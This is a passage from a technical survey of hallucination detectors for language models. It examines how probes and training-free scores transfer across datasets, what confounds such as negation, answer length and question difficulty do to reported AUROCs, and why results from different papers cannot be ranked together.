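$$\frac{1}{m}\log\det\left(HH^\top\right),$$

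where *H* is the matrix of hidden states at one layer, with a row for each of the *m* tokens. It is high when the vectors are long and point in many directions. Matrix entropy measures how evenly the vectors spread over directions, and the attention score measures how much each token attends to itself.

The model read sentences built from a template, such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438", rather than writing its own answers. The wrong versions contained a different number. The questions covered multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a sequence. These are the AUROCs for the largest errors, at the best layer in each case.

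| | Multiplication | History | Counting | All three mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden score | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Attention score | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The scores differ far more between subjects than between right and wrong answers.

Yeats and colleagues corrected for this by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. They added −5, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 5 to the number in the answer, computed the score *f* for all six copies, and took

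$$f^*=\frac{f-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the six scores. If the original answer is correct, changing it should raise the score, so *f*\* should be low. If it was already wrong, changing it should make little difference. On the mixture with the smallest errors, the hidden score rose from 0.56 to 0.96, matrix entropy from 0.55 to 0.96 and the attention score from 0.55 to 0.89.

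Aligning the three subjects can't explain all of this gain. On the same small errors, the hidden score had AUROCs of 0.88, 0.66 and 0.51 in the separate subjects, an average of 0.68. Removing only the offsets between subjects should bring the mixture's AUROC to about that average. The rest of the gain probably comes from comparing answers to the same question, which also removes differences between questions within a subject.

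The experiment also favours the method. In the small counting errors, the answer was always off by one, so one of the six copies always contained the correct answer. If errors of each size were equally common within a subject, about two thirds of all the wrong answers had a correct copy. When that copy gets a low score, the wrong original's score looks high by comparison. A model's real mistakes are not usually that close to the truth, and plausible alternatives are harder to construct for a name or a worked solution than for a number.

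### Wording

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reconstructed SAPLMA on LLaMA 30B and tested whether it depends on how a statement is phrased. Like Azaria and Mitchell, they trained it on true and false statements about several topics and tested it on a topic left out of training. Accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts and 72% to 77% on companies, depending on the layer.

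They then negated the test statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to 37–41% on the facts and 43–56% on the companies. Adding more training data helped only a little. Probes trained on the original facts and a set of negated company statements classified 53–60% of the negated facts correctly. With the two datasets swapped, they classified 57–63% of the negated company statements correctly. These figures are slightly generous because they come from the best of ten probes for each layer and dataset.

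Levinstein and Herrmann think such a probe might detect, for example, whether a sentence is true and contains no negation. That probe would classify every negated statement as false and be right about half the time, because about half of them are false. The scores on negated facts are near 40%, which doesn't fit this explanation and suggests instead that the probe responds to whether the words belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together in both the original sentence and its negation, so the probe would tend to be right about the original and wrong about the negation.

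*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the weakness to the language model rather than the probe. In its experiments, four kinds of probe were trained on affirmative statements and tested on negated statements about the same facts, for six topics. Transfer succeeded on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four each for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-70B. The four kinds of probe performed almost equally well on the stronger models, which supports this explanation. But any AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, counted as success, and the comparison did not include LLaMA 30B.

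The same paper also replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones. Probes trained on statements about animals then scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the real model. The signal must therefore come from what the model learned in training, but that could be which words usually appear together rather than which statements are true.

Question-answering datasets contain few negated answers, but some of their questions are negated, which has the same effect. For example, the correct answer to "Which of these is not a mammal?" is the option that least fits the word "mammal". Scoring such questions separately would be a simple test for a detector trained on multiple-choice data.

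Wording can also reveal who wrote an answer. In HaluEval, ChatGPT produced the pairs of correct and hallucinated answers. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports that a text-similarity measure reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on this dataset without using hidden states. The paper's probe, which uses differences between the hidden states of several layers, scored 0.96 on the supplied answers with Llama-3.3-70B, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) similarly found that SAPLMA performed poorly on sentences that a language model had generated from TriviaQA, even though it was trained on sentences of that kind. Adjusting the cut-off made no significant difference. The control here is to test detectors on answers from the model under study, alongside a text-only baseline.

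### Length

Answer length can inflate a detector's AUROC by affecting both the detector and the grader. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that grading errors unrelated to the detector's scores only pull its AUROC towards 0.5. Errors that depend on something that also affects those scores, such as answer length, can raise or lower the AUROC.

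Suppose 50 of 100 answers are right and 50 wrong, and half of each group are long. A detector that flags long answers has an AUROC of 0.50. Now suppose the grader marks 10 of the 25 long correct answers as wrong. The answers labeled as hallucinations are then 35 long and 25 short, those labeled correct are 15 long and 25 short, and the detector's AUROC rises to 0.60. If the 10 errors had been spread evenly over long and short answers, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.50.

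ROUGE-L can mark a correct answer as wrong because it is long. For the reference "Vedas", the answer "the four Vedas of Hinduism" scores 0.33, but repeating that answer lowers the score to 0.18, below the 0.3 cut-off for a correct answer. Many detectors' scores also depend on length. For example, the probability of a whole answer falls with every token.

Santilli and colleagues compared eight detectors across four models, four datasets and seven grading methods. Detectors that measured only answer length were competitive when the grader compared words or embeddings, but came last when a language model judged the answers. Human ratings of 450 answers agreed best with the language-model judges.

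*The Illusion of Progress* found that answer length remains useful for detecting hallucinations even when a language model judges the answers. The table shows AUROCs averaged over NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA, with five example answers in the prompt.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
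| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |

Wrong answers really do tend to be longer in these datasets, so biased grading can't be the whole explanation. Refusals may contribute to the difference between the two studies, because *The Illusion of Progress* counts them as hallucinations, and a sentence saying that the model doesn't know is longer than an answer that is just a name.

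EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so it may largely measure length. Perplexity's correlation with length was 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral. A length cue can therefore change direction between models, and it could do the same between datasets. In trivia, a long answer may signal evasion. In mathematics, it may mean that the problem was hard, but it may also mean that the model wrote out its working and so avoided a mistake. Reporting a length-only baseline on every target dataset would show how much of a detector's transfer could be explained by length. Comparing only right and wrong answers of similar length would remove length's contribution.

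### Question difficulty and topic

A classifier that sees only the question can do very well when some questions are much harder for the model than others. Suppose it knows the probability *p* that the model will get each question wrong, and that *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Among the wrong answers, *p* then has density 2*p*, and the share of correct answers that come from easier questions is $2p-p^2$. The classifier's AUROC is

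$$\int_0^1 2p\,(2p-p^2)\,dp=\frac{5}{6}\approx 0.83,$$

although it knows nothing about the answers. In practice a classifier has to estimate *p*, but the question embeddings in the study by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues came close to this on TriviaQA.

Cavus and colleagues kept only questions that the model always or never gets right, which further raises the AUROC that a classifier can reach from the question alone. Whether an answer is correct then depends almost entirely on the question, so this AUROC could in principle approach 1. Their neuron classifiers may have detected errors in the answers, or may only have recognised the questions that the model fails, and results on this dataset cannot show which.

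Difficulty is a more useful cue than topic. Users want to know when a model is likely to get a question wrong, and signs of difficulty such as an obscure name may predict errors on several factual datasets. A list of the model's weak topics is of little use outside the dataset it came from. The controls described earlier, a question-only baseline and comparisons between answers to the same question, control for both cues. A transfer test should run the baseline on both the source and target datasets.

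### What failed transfer does not prove

A probe trained on trivia may fail on word problems because it learned only features of the trivia dataset, or because it learned a real sign that the model lacks a fact, which is absent when the model slips in a calculation. Results on word problems can't distinguish these explanations, but a further test on trivia can help. If the probe still separates right from wrong answers to the same trivia question, with length and format held constant, then difficulty, topic, length and format cannot explain its success there, and its signal would be specific to one kind of error rather than an artefact of the dataset.

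The useful information may also be in different layers for different datasets. In experiments by Yeats and colleagues, wrong products stood out most at layers 30 and 31, near the end of the model, while wrong historical dates mostly stood out around layer 16. A detector fixed at layer 30 because that layer worked well on multiplication could miss much of the signal in history. They chose the best layers using the test answers, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the gap between the two tasks is wide and similar for all three scores.

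Sometimes a detector may fail on a new dataset only because its scores have all shifted up or down. The hidden states form separate clusters for different tasks, so a cut-off from one task may put every answer from another on the same side. This may have happened in the transfer from RAGTruth to SQuAD, where the logistic regression had an F1 of 0.33. A classifier gets about that F1 by giving every answer the same label when the two classes are equally common. The logistic regression's AUROC of 0.514 also nearly matches its reported recall of 0.51, which appears to be an average over the two classes. The two would match if Dubanowska and colleagues had computed the AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. The AUROC may therefore reflect a misplaced cut-off, and the logistic regression could rank the answers better than 0.514 suggests. This explanation fits SAPLMA's AUROC of 0.552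 less well. SAPLMA flagged every hallucination in SQuAD and nearly every other answer, so its yes-or-no predictions would give an AUROC only just above 0.5. The higher figure presumably reflects its ranking of the answers.

### What successful transfer does not prove

The negation tests show that probes can transfer to new topics without detecting truth. After training on other topics, the probes were over 80% accurate on scientific facts, but they did worse than chance when the same facts were negated. All the training and test topics had shared a style of sentence, and the probes had apparently relied on a feature that coincides with truth in that style.

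Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that could pass such a test, including that a statement is commonly believed, easy to verify online or socially acceptable to assert. They argue that labelled data can't rule all of these out, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled. Confidence is the most obvious candidate when the statements are a model's own answers. Perplexity performs above chance on all six datasets of the benchmark by Deng and colleagues, so a probe that only estimates the model's confidence should also transfer among them. A probe could also transfer between multiple-choice datasets by relying on a cue in their shared answer format.

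*Probing the Geometry of Truth* tests a more demanding transfer, from short statements to a model's own answers. A probe trained on the statements was used to classify answers to TriviaQA questions, with 20 answers sampled per question. Of these answers, 55% were correct. The probe accepted 80% of all the answers, and 64% of those it accepted were correct, which means that only about 20% of the rejected answers were. This filtering is useful, but most of the correct answers come from easy questions, so a probe that detected familiar questions could produce the same pattern. The paper acknowledges that its probes probably capture the overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective truth.

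To tell whether a detector tracks truth or a property that usually accompanies it, researchers can test it on cases where the two disagree. For example, many people wrongly believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains. If a model confidently repeats this claim, a detector of truth should flag it, while a detector of confidence or common belief would let it pass. Obscure but correct answers test whether a detector makes the opposite mistake of flagging true statements.

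Mathematics makes part of this easier, because a program can check answers to problems nobody has seen. Hardly anyone has a belief about 531 × 955, so a detector that transfers from trivia to fresh multiplication problems can't rely on what people commonly believe, though it could still rely on the model's confidence. The trivia-trained probe of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did transfer to simple arithmetic, but it may only have recognised which questions were products. A stricter test would use only multiplication, with numbers of equal length.

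## Detection methods designed to transfer

A detector trained on hidden states can learn the shortcuts described so far because the hidden state encodes a question's topic, format and difficulty as well as any information the model has about the answer. Methods built for transfer aim to keep topic, format and difficulty from influencing the detector. PRISM changes the model's input text before the hidden state is extracted. ICR Probe, TriLens, question-answer orthogonal decomposition and keyword perturbation replace the hidden state with other features. SpikeScore keeps an ordinary detector but measures how its score changes during a conversation, and energy scores use no labels.

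### PRISM: a question about the answer

In *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) put each statement inside a question about its truth and read the model's hidden state at the end of the question. They then train SAPLMA or a mass-mean probe on these states as usual. A language model's hidden states serve mainly to predict the next word, and after a plain statement about a city, the next word has little to do with whether the statement is true. After the question, the next word is likely to be "yes" or "no", so the hidden state should contain the model's judgement.

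They had GPT-4o write ten versions of the question and compared them by a variance ratio. If θ is the mass-mean direction and Σ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the ratio is

$$R=\frac{\theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2\,\operatorname{tr}\Sigma},$$

the share of the total variance that lies along the direction separating true from false. The chosen version, which asks whether the statement accurately reflects the truth, had an average ratio of 0.151 over six topics, compared with 0.073 for the bare statements.

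The ratio is only a rough guide to which version transfers best. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the ratio and accuracy on new topics, but this includes the bare statements, which score far below the ten questions on both measures. Without them, the correlation is 0.56. They also computed the ratio with labels from all six topics, including the ones they later tested on. This leak probably matters little, because even the worst question raised the mass-mean probe's accuracy from 56% to 69%.

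Adding a question also brought the topics' directions closer together. With a simple version of the question, the cosine between the mass-mean directions for animals and cities rose from 0.44 to 0.80, and the average over all 15 pairs of topics rose from 0.46 to 0.79. The angle between these directions directly affects how well mass-mean probes transfer. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy on new topics rose from 56% to 75% for the mass-mean probe and from 66% to 77% for SAPLMA. With PRISM, the accuracy of SAPLMA trained on affirmative statements rose from 49% to 73% on negated statements, but reached only 53% on statements joined by "or".

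Most of these tests use short true or false statements that the model did not write. The one exception uses Llama-2-7B's answers to 790 questions from TruthfulQA. Zhang and colleagues trained on the first fifth of the questions and tested on the rest, which come from the same dataset but mostly belong to other categories. PRISM raised SAPLMA's AUROC from 0.665 to 0.725 under the strictest of three grading cut-offs.

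PRISM also does well on the harder six-dataset benchmark of Deng and colleagues. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raises SAPLMA's average on new datasets from 0.576 to 0.703. The gain is largest for detectors trained on the two multiple-choice datasets, from 0.522 to 0.705 for CommonsenseQA and from 0.507 to 0.697 for Belebele. This supports the explanation that detectors trained on these datasets transfer so poorly because of the answer format. With PRISM, the detector always reads the end of the same question, whether the answer before it was a name or one of five options. For detectors trained on MATH, the gain is much smaller, from 0.600 to 0.648.

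PRISM needs one extra pass through the model but generates no text. Like LaaB, it depends on the model's ability to judge its own answer, so it is unlikely to catch an error that the model confidently judges to be correct. The detector may also be detecting little more than whether the model is about to output "yes" or "no". Zhang and colleagues checked this by labelling a statement true whenever "yes" was more probable than "no", which gave 62% accuracy, compared with PRISM's 77%. But a model biased towards "yes" would do badly under that rule even if its probabilities ranked the statements well, so an AUROC would be a better test.

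### ICR Probe and TriLens: a few numbers per layer

ICR Probe reduces the detector's input to one number per layer. This number summarises how the layer updates the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. For a model with 32 layers, the classifier has 32 inputs and about 15,000 weights, compared with 1.1 million for SAPLMA, so it has much less capacity to learn topics. It needs no extra text from the model. On the six-dataset benchmark it averages 0.738 to 0.746, depending on the language model, the highest of the detectors there that work from a single answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, its average over the five targets ranges from 0.706 when trained on SVAMP to 0.807 when trained on CoQA.

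TriLens, from Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, also summarises each layer but measures uncertainty. It uses the logit lens, a technique that treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were the final one. Applying the model's last normalisation and its output matrix $W_U$ to a vector *z* gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and TriLens keeps only the entropy:

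$$p=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl(W_U\operatorname{Norm}(z)\bigr),\qquad H(z)=-\sum_{v}p_v\log p_v .$$

It does this at three places in each layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the feed-forward part, and the residual stream. For Llama-3-8B that makes 96 numbers, which go into a small neural network.

Entropy discards most information about the topic because it doesn't depend on which words are involved. A layer whose prediction is split evenly between "Paris" and "Lyon" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and so does one split evenly between "mitosis" and "meiosis". Yang and colleagues expect uncertainty to fall steadily through the layers for a correct answer and to stay high or rise again for a wrong one.

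They tested transfer among HaluEval, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, with 10,000 examples from each and equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers.

| Detector | Same dataset | Other datasets | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriLens | 0.907 | 0.848 | 0.059 |
| ICR Probe | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.087 |
| SAPLMA | 0.778 | 0.678 | 0.100 |

TriLens came first for all 12 combinations of source and target, and its score never fell below 0.79. Its larger input does not explain the lead. In a separate test within single datasets, repeating the residual-stream entropies three times to match TriLens's number of inputs barely changed a linear probe's performance.

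All four datasets ask for facts or for answers from a text, and none tests mathematics. It is also doubtful how far the results apply to a model's own mistakes. ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated answers in HaluEval, and Yang and colleagues explain their method by describing a model that partly recalls the right answer but has a wrong one forced on it. This is a serious concern because, in the earlier finding, a direction learned from supplied answers dropped to chance on a model's own answers.

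Transfer may also suffer because the most informative layer varies between datasets. In Llama-3-8B, the residual-stream entropy separates right from wrong answers best at layer 10 or 11 on HaluEval and SQuAD, and at layer 31, the last layer, on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. TriLens uses every layer, so it always includes the most informative one, but a classifier trained on SQuAD might give layer 31 too little weight for HotpotQA or TriviaQA. The good transfer results suggest that this does only limited harm among these four datasets.

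Each of the 96 readouts covers a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so computing all of them for one scored token takes roughly as much arithmetic as running Llama-3-8B on six or seven more tokens.

### Removing the question from the answer

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, try to remove the topic geometrically. Their method, question-answer orthogonal decomposition, takes the hidden state $h_Q$ at the end of the question and $h_A$ at the end of the answer, and subtracts the part of the answer's state that points in the question's direction:

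$$v_\perp=h_A-\frac{h_A\cdot h_Q}{\lVert h_Q\rVert^2}\,h_Q .$$

For example, if the question's vector is (2, 0) and the answer's is (4, 3), removing the part of the answer's vector that lies along the question's leaves (0, 3). The method computes this remainder at every layer. It then selects layers where the two classes have well-separated averages and little spread, avoiding layers similar to those already chosen. Within each selected layer, it passes the most informative entries to a neural network.

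Yao and colleagues trained on a mixture of TriviaQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions and tested on the biomedical questions of BioASQ. The table compares this with training on BioASQ itself.

| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, transferred | Decomposition, trained on BioASQ | Decomposition, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.757 | 0.592 | 0.746 | 0.722 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.792 | 0.568 | 0.775 | 0.756 |
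| Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.553 | 0.784 | 0.767 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.832 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.775 |

The decomposition's score drops by about 0.02 in transfer, while SAPLMA's drops by around 0.2. The decomposition does slightly worse than SAPLMA when both are trained on BioASQ, so the subtraction also removes some useful information. Adding the question's state back as a separate input gives the best results when training on BioASQ, at 0.857 for Qwen3-14B, but lowers the transferred score to 0.716.

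However, a variant of the detector that uses only the question scores 0.711 on Qwen3-14B and 0.730 on Qwen3-30B-A3B after the same transfer. Much of the signal that transfers to BioASQ may therefore reflect question difficulty, or the difference between yes-no questions and other questions. A detector that uses the question's and answer's states without subtraction scores 0.699 on the smaller model and 0.761 on the larger one. The subtraction adds 0.07 on one model but only 0.01 on the other, and these figures come from a single random seed.

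On Qwen3-14B, the method takes 0.013 seconds per question, about 2% of the time needed to generate the answer. Yao and colleagues did not test the method on mathematics, and they note that hidden states may have a different geometry there. The last token of a long solution may also have little to do with the question's topic, and subtracting the question's direction would not help locate a mistake in the middle.

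### Removing keywords from the question

The method in *When the Wrong Key Wins* tests which words in a question the answer depends on. It needs two candidate answers: the one the model chose, $y_c$, and an alternative, $y_a$. The margin between them is

$$m(x)=\ell(y_c\mid x)-\ell(y_a\mid x),$$

where ℓ is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens given the question *x*. The method neutralises one keyword at a time, by replacing its input vector with the average over the vocabulary, and records how the margin changes. It then removes an influential keyword and repeats the measurements on the remaining ones. A classifier trained on labelled answers takes the results of both rounds as input.

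The idea is that a wrong answer often rests on one misleading association. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly chose Peter Higgs over Stephen Hawking by a margin of 0.67. Removing the phrase "received an honorary doctorate" changed the margin to −0.33, so the model favoured Hawking. In another example, the model correctly chose Shinya Yamanaka by a margin of 1.63. Removing the most influential phrase reduced the margin to 0.01, which nearly eliminated the preference but did not reverse it.

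The classifier was trained on ScientistQA, a set of questions about which of two scientists fits a description. Without further training, it scored 0.931 on similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, compared with 0.612 for SAPLMA and 0.563 for ICR Probe. This shows transfer to new subjects in the same question format. The new questions may also be easier, because the classifier scored only 0.794 on ScientistQA itself. There is no result for a detector trained on the new subjects to compare with.

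The method also scores 0.949 on TriviaQA, 0.919 on DROP and 0.747 on GSM8K, but each classifier appears to have been trained and tested on the same dataset. These results therefore don't show whether a classifier trained on trivia would work on DROP, which mixes reading and calculation. The low score on GSM8K fits the method's premise, since an error in a long calculation doesn't have to depend on any one word in the problem. SelfCheckGPT, which needs no training, scores 0.790 on GSM8K.

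Testing every keyword twice requires many passes through the model. Using attention or gradients to pick the most promising keywords first reduces the computation, and the transferred score stays at 0.922 or 0.928. For open questions, another language model has to generate the alternative answer, and a poor alternative could make the margin uninformative.

### SpikeScore: fluctuations over a conversation

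Deng and colleagues base their method, SpikeScore, on the observation that a model tends to waver when it has to keep discussing a wrong answer. In one of their examples, a mother makes 14 cookies for two guests, and the model answers that each guest gets five. When asked to analyse this further, it corrects the answer to seven. In the next turn it goes back to five, on the grounds that some cookies might be saved for later.

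The method extends each answer into a conversation of 20 turns. The follow-up prompts come from a fixed library and grow more demanding, from simple encouragement to requests for criticism. A SAPLMA detector trained on the source dataset scores every turn, giving $S_1,\dots,S_{20}$, and SpikeScore is the largest second difference:

$$\max_{2\le k\le 19}\;\bigl|S_{k+1}-2S_k+S_{k-1}\bigr| .$$

Suppose the first five scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. The second differences are 0.5, −1.2 and 0.5, so the SpikeScore is 1.2. A steady rise from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 gives 0, because all the steps are equal.

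The formula helps explain why the method transfers. If SAPLMA scores everything in a new dataset 0.3 too high, a fixed cut-off for SAPLMA could become unreliable, but the second differences stay the same, so SpikeScore is unaffected. The exception is an offset that pushes all scores close to 1, which leaves no room for spikes. However, a sequence that stays at 0.9 throughout has a SpikeScore of 0. If the model keeps giving answers that support a misconception for 20 turns, SpikeScore may not flag the original answer even when SAPLMA would.

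The table gives average AUROCs on new datasets in the six-dataset benchmark. InterrogateLLM is a training-free method in which the model tries to reconstruct the question from its answer.

| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterrogateLLM | 0.650 | 0.702 | 0.670 | 0.683 |
| PRISM | 0.695 | 0.703 | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| ICR Probe | 0.746 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.744 |
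| SpikeScore | 0.747 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.787 |

SpikeScore has the highest average on every model, but on Llama-3.2-3B its lead over ICR Probe is 0.001. The lead is about 0.04 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models correct themselves more readily, which makes the spikes clearer.

Results are lower when training on CoQA and testing on MATH, at 0.73 to 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B. They are still better than those of the training-free detectors, such as InterrogateLLM (0.692) and perplexity (0.631). This is the clearest evidence in these papers that a detector trained without any mathematics can beat training-free methods on mathematical problems. Telling the models never to contradict the user or point out errors changed SpikeScore's results on MATH by at most 0.016 on four models. The models usually stopped following this instruction after four or five turns.

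Because it uses twenty turns, this method needs by far the most computation of those that train on labels. Deng and colleagues found that performance levels off after 15 to 20 turns and then sometimes declines, because even conversations that began with a correct answer eventually become unstable.

#### An inconsistency in the results

Deng and colleagues also computed SpikeScore from measures that require no training. Using perplexity instead of SAPLMA, SpikeScore averages 0.716 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.643 for perplexity alone. This suggests that much of the signal comes from the conversation rather than the labels.

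But the individual entries don't add up. As in the perplexity example earlier, each entry for a training-free detector should be the mean of its AUROCs on the other five datasets. The AUROC on any dataset is then the sum of the six entries minus five times the entry listed under that dataset. For CoQA and Llama-3.2-3B, this gives

$$4.073-5\times 0.809=0.03,$$

which would mean that the detector ranks almost every pair of CoQA answers backwards. Either the table contains an error, or the runs listed under CoQA differed in some way that has nothing to do with training. CoQA is also the best source dataset for SpikeScore, PRISM and ICR Probe, so it would be worth checking whether the same problem affects those results.

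#### What the theorem guarantees

Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well SpikeScore separates the two classes. Let *X* be the SpikeScore of a random hallucinated answer and *Y* that of a random correct one, drawn independently. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can fall far below its mean, gives

$$P(X>Y)\;\ge\;\frac{(\mathbb{E}X-\mathbb{E}Y)^2}{\operatorname{Var}X+\operatorname{Var}Y+(\mathbb{E}X-\mathbb{E}Y)^2}$$

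whenever *X* has the larger mean. The left side is the probability that AUROC measures, apart from ties.

The theorem then makes three assumptions, which Deng and colleagues base on measurements with Llama-3.1-8B. Hallucinated answers have a mean more than twice that of correct answers. Their standard deviation is at most 2.5 times as large. And the standard deviation for correct answers is at most 0.2 of their mean. In the worst case allowed, correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and hallucinated answers have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The bound is then

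$$\frac{1}{0.25+0.04+1}=0.775 .$$

Some of the reported averages are below this bound, such as SpikeScore's 0.745 on Llama-3.1-8B with CommonsenseQA as the source. This does not contradict the bound, because Deng and colleagues measured the means and standard deviations on a mixture of the five test datasets, and the bound applies to the pooled AUROC of that mixture. The 0.745 is an average of separate AUROCs, and as shown earlier, such an average can be higher or lower than the pooled AUROC.

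The low average shows that the assumptions fail on some individual datasets. If they held on each of the five test datasets, each AUROC would be at least 0.775, and so would the average. They must also fail on MATH for the detector trained on CoQA, since its AUROC there is about 0.74. The constants also do not hold for every model. Deng and colleagues report separability of only 0.710 on the mixture for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.739 for Qwen3-8B.

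The theorem is therefore correct but of little use for predicting transfer. Checking its assumptions on a new dataset requires labelled answers from that dataset, and a developer with those labels could measure the AUROC directly.

### Energy scores that need no training

Energy scores are training-free detectors that use the logits, the numbers a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities. If $z_t(v)$ is the logit of token *v* at step *t*, the softmax gives the probability of the chosen token $y_t$ as

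$$p(y_t)=\frac{e^{z_t(y_t)}}{\sum_v e^{z_t(v)}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log p(y_t)=L_t-z_t(y_t),\quad L_t=\log\sum_v e^{z_t(v)} .$$

The negative logit is called the token's energy, by analogy with physics. Converting logits to probabilities discards part of this information. Logits of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do logits of 12 and 11, although each energy differs by 10 between the two cases.

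Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantic Energy* that semantic entropy misses some of a model's uncertainty because it uses probabilities. Their score also groups sampled answers by meaning, but it uses energies computed from the logits. This could help when all the samples agree, because semantic entropy is then always 0 but the energy can still vary. They report better detection on several benchmarks, though the method still requires several samples per question.

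Spilled energy compares the logits of two successive steps. Suppose $e^{z_t(y_t)}$ is an unnormalised probability for the text up to and including $y_t$. At the next step, each $e^{z_{t+1}(v)}$ is then an unnormalised probability for the same text followed by *v*. Adding these up over all possible next tokens should give back the probability of the text itself, so $L_{t+1}$ should equal $z_t(y_t)$. The spilled energy is the difference:

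$$\Delta_t=L_{t+1}-z_t(y_t).$$

If the chosen token has a logit of 8.0 and the next step has $L_{t+1}=9.5$, the spill is 1.5. Summing over an answer of *T* tokens shows how the spill is related to the answer's probability:

$$-\log p(y)=L_1-z_T(y_T)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Delta_t .$$

Dividing the negative log-probability on the left by the number of tokens gives the perplexity score used throughout these studies. Spilled energy is one part of that log-probability, measured at individual steps, such as the token that contains the answer. It requires almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the logits.

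The method's weakness is that standard training doesn't penalize a large spill. Adding the same constant to every logit at one step changes the spill but leaves the probabilities, and therefore the training loss, unchanged. A correct answer can have a large spill, and the usual size may differ between trivia and mathematics. The derivation doesn't establish that errors cause larger spills, so this has to be tested empirically.

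To replace trained detectors on mathematics, an energy score has to beat the existing training-free detectors. For Llama-3.1-8B, InterrogateLLM scores 0.692 on MATH and 0.687 on SVAMP, and EigenScore scores 0.656 and 0.688. Both require running the model several times. Perplexity, which like spilled energy needs only the original answer, scores 0.631 on MATH and 0.602 on SVAMP.

### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked together

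The papers in this section tested their methods on different data, as SAPLMA's results in the same tests show, so the detector with the highest numbers is not necessarily the best.

| Method | Transfer test | AUROC | SAPLMA in the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword perturbation | scientists to other subjects | 0.931 | 0.612 |
| TriLens | among four question-answering datasets | 0.848 | 0.678 |
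| SpikeScore | among six datasets, two of them mathematical | 0.786 | 0.576 |
| Orthogonal decomposition | three general datasets to BioASQ | 0.767 | 0.553 |
| ICR Probe | among the same six datasets as SpikeScore | 0.744 | 0.576 |
| PRISM | among the same six datasets as SpikeScore | 0.703 | 0.576 |

(The figures for SpikeScore, ICR Probe, PRISM and keyword perturbation come from Llama-3.1-8B, and those for orthogonal decomposition from Qwen3-14B.)

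TriLens scores 0.062 higher than SpikeScore, but SAPLMA scores 0.102 higher in the TriLens test than in the SpikeScore test, likely because the tests differ. The TriLens test leaves out mathematics and multiple choice, and it gives each detector 8,000 training examples, compared with at most 2,000 in the six-dataset benchmark. At least some of its wrong answers came from another model. Any of these differences could make transfer easier for every detector.

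Whether TriLens ranks ahead of SpikeScore depends on which detector is used to adjust for the difference between their tests. SAPLMA scores 0.102 higher in TriLens's test than in SpikeScore's, and subtracting that difference would lower TriLens from 0.848 to 0.746, behind SpikeScore. ICR Probe scores 0.738 in TriLens's test and 0.744 in SpikeScore's, so adjusting by that difference would raise TriLens to 0.854 and keep it ahead. The change of datasets affects each detector differently, so no single correction works for all of them.

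Only comparisons within a single paper are fairly safe, and even these usually come from the people who designed the winning method. A fair ranking would require running all of these detectors on the same answers from the same models, with equal amounts of training data. For transfer to mathematics, it would also require the stricter test, which excludes all mathematical datasets from training. PRISM, ICR Probe and SpikeScore come closest because they share a benchmark, but the main comparison averages mathematics with the other targets. The papers that introduced TriLens and orthogonal decomposition include no transfer results on mathematics.
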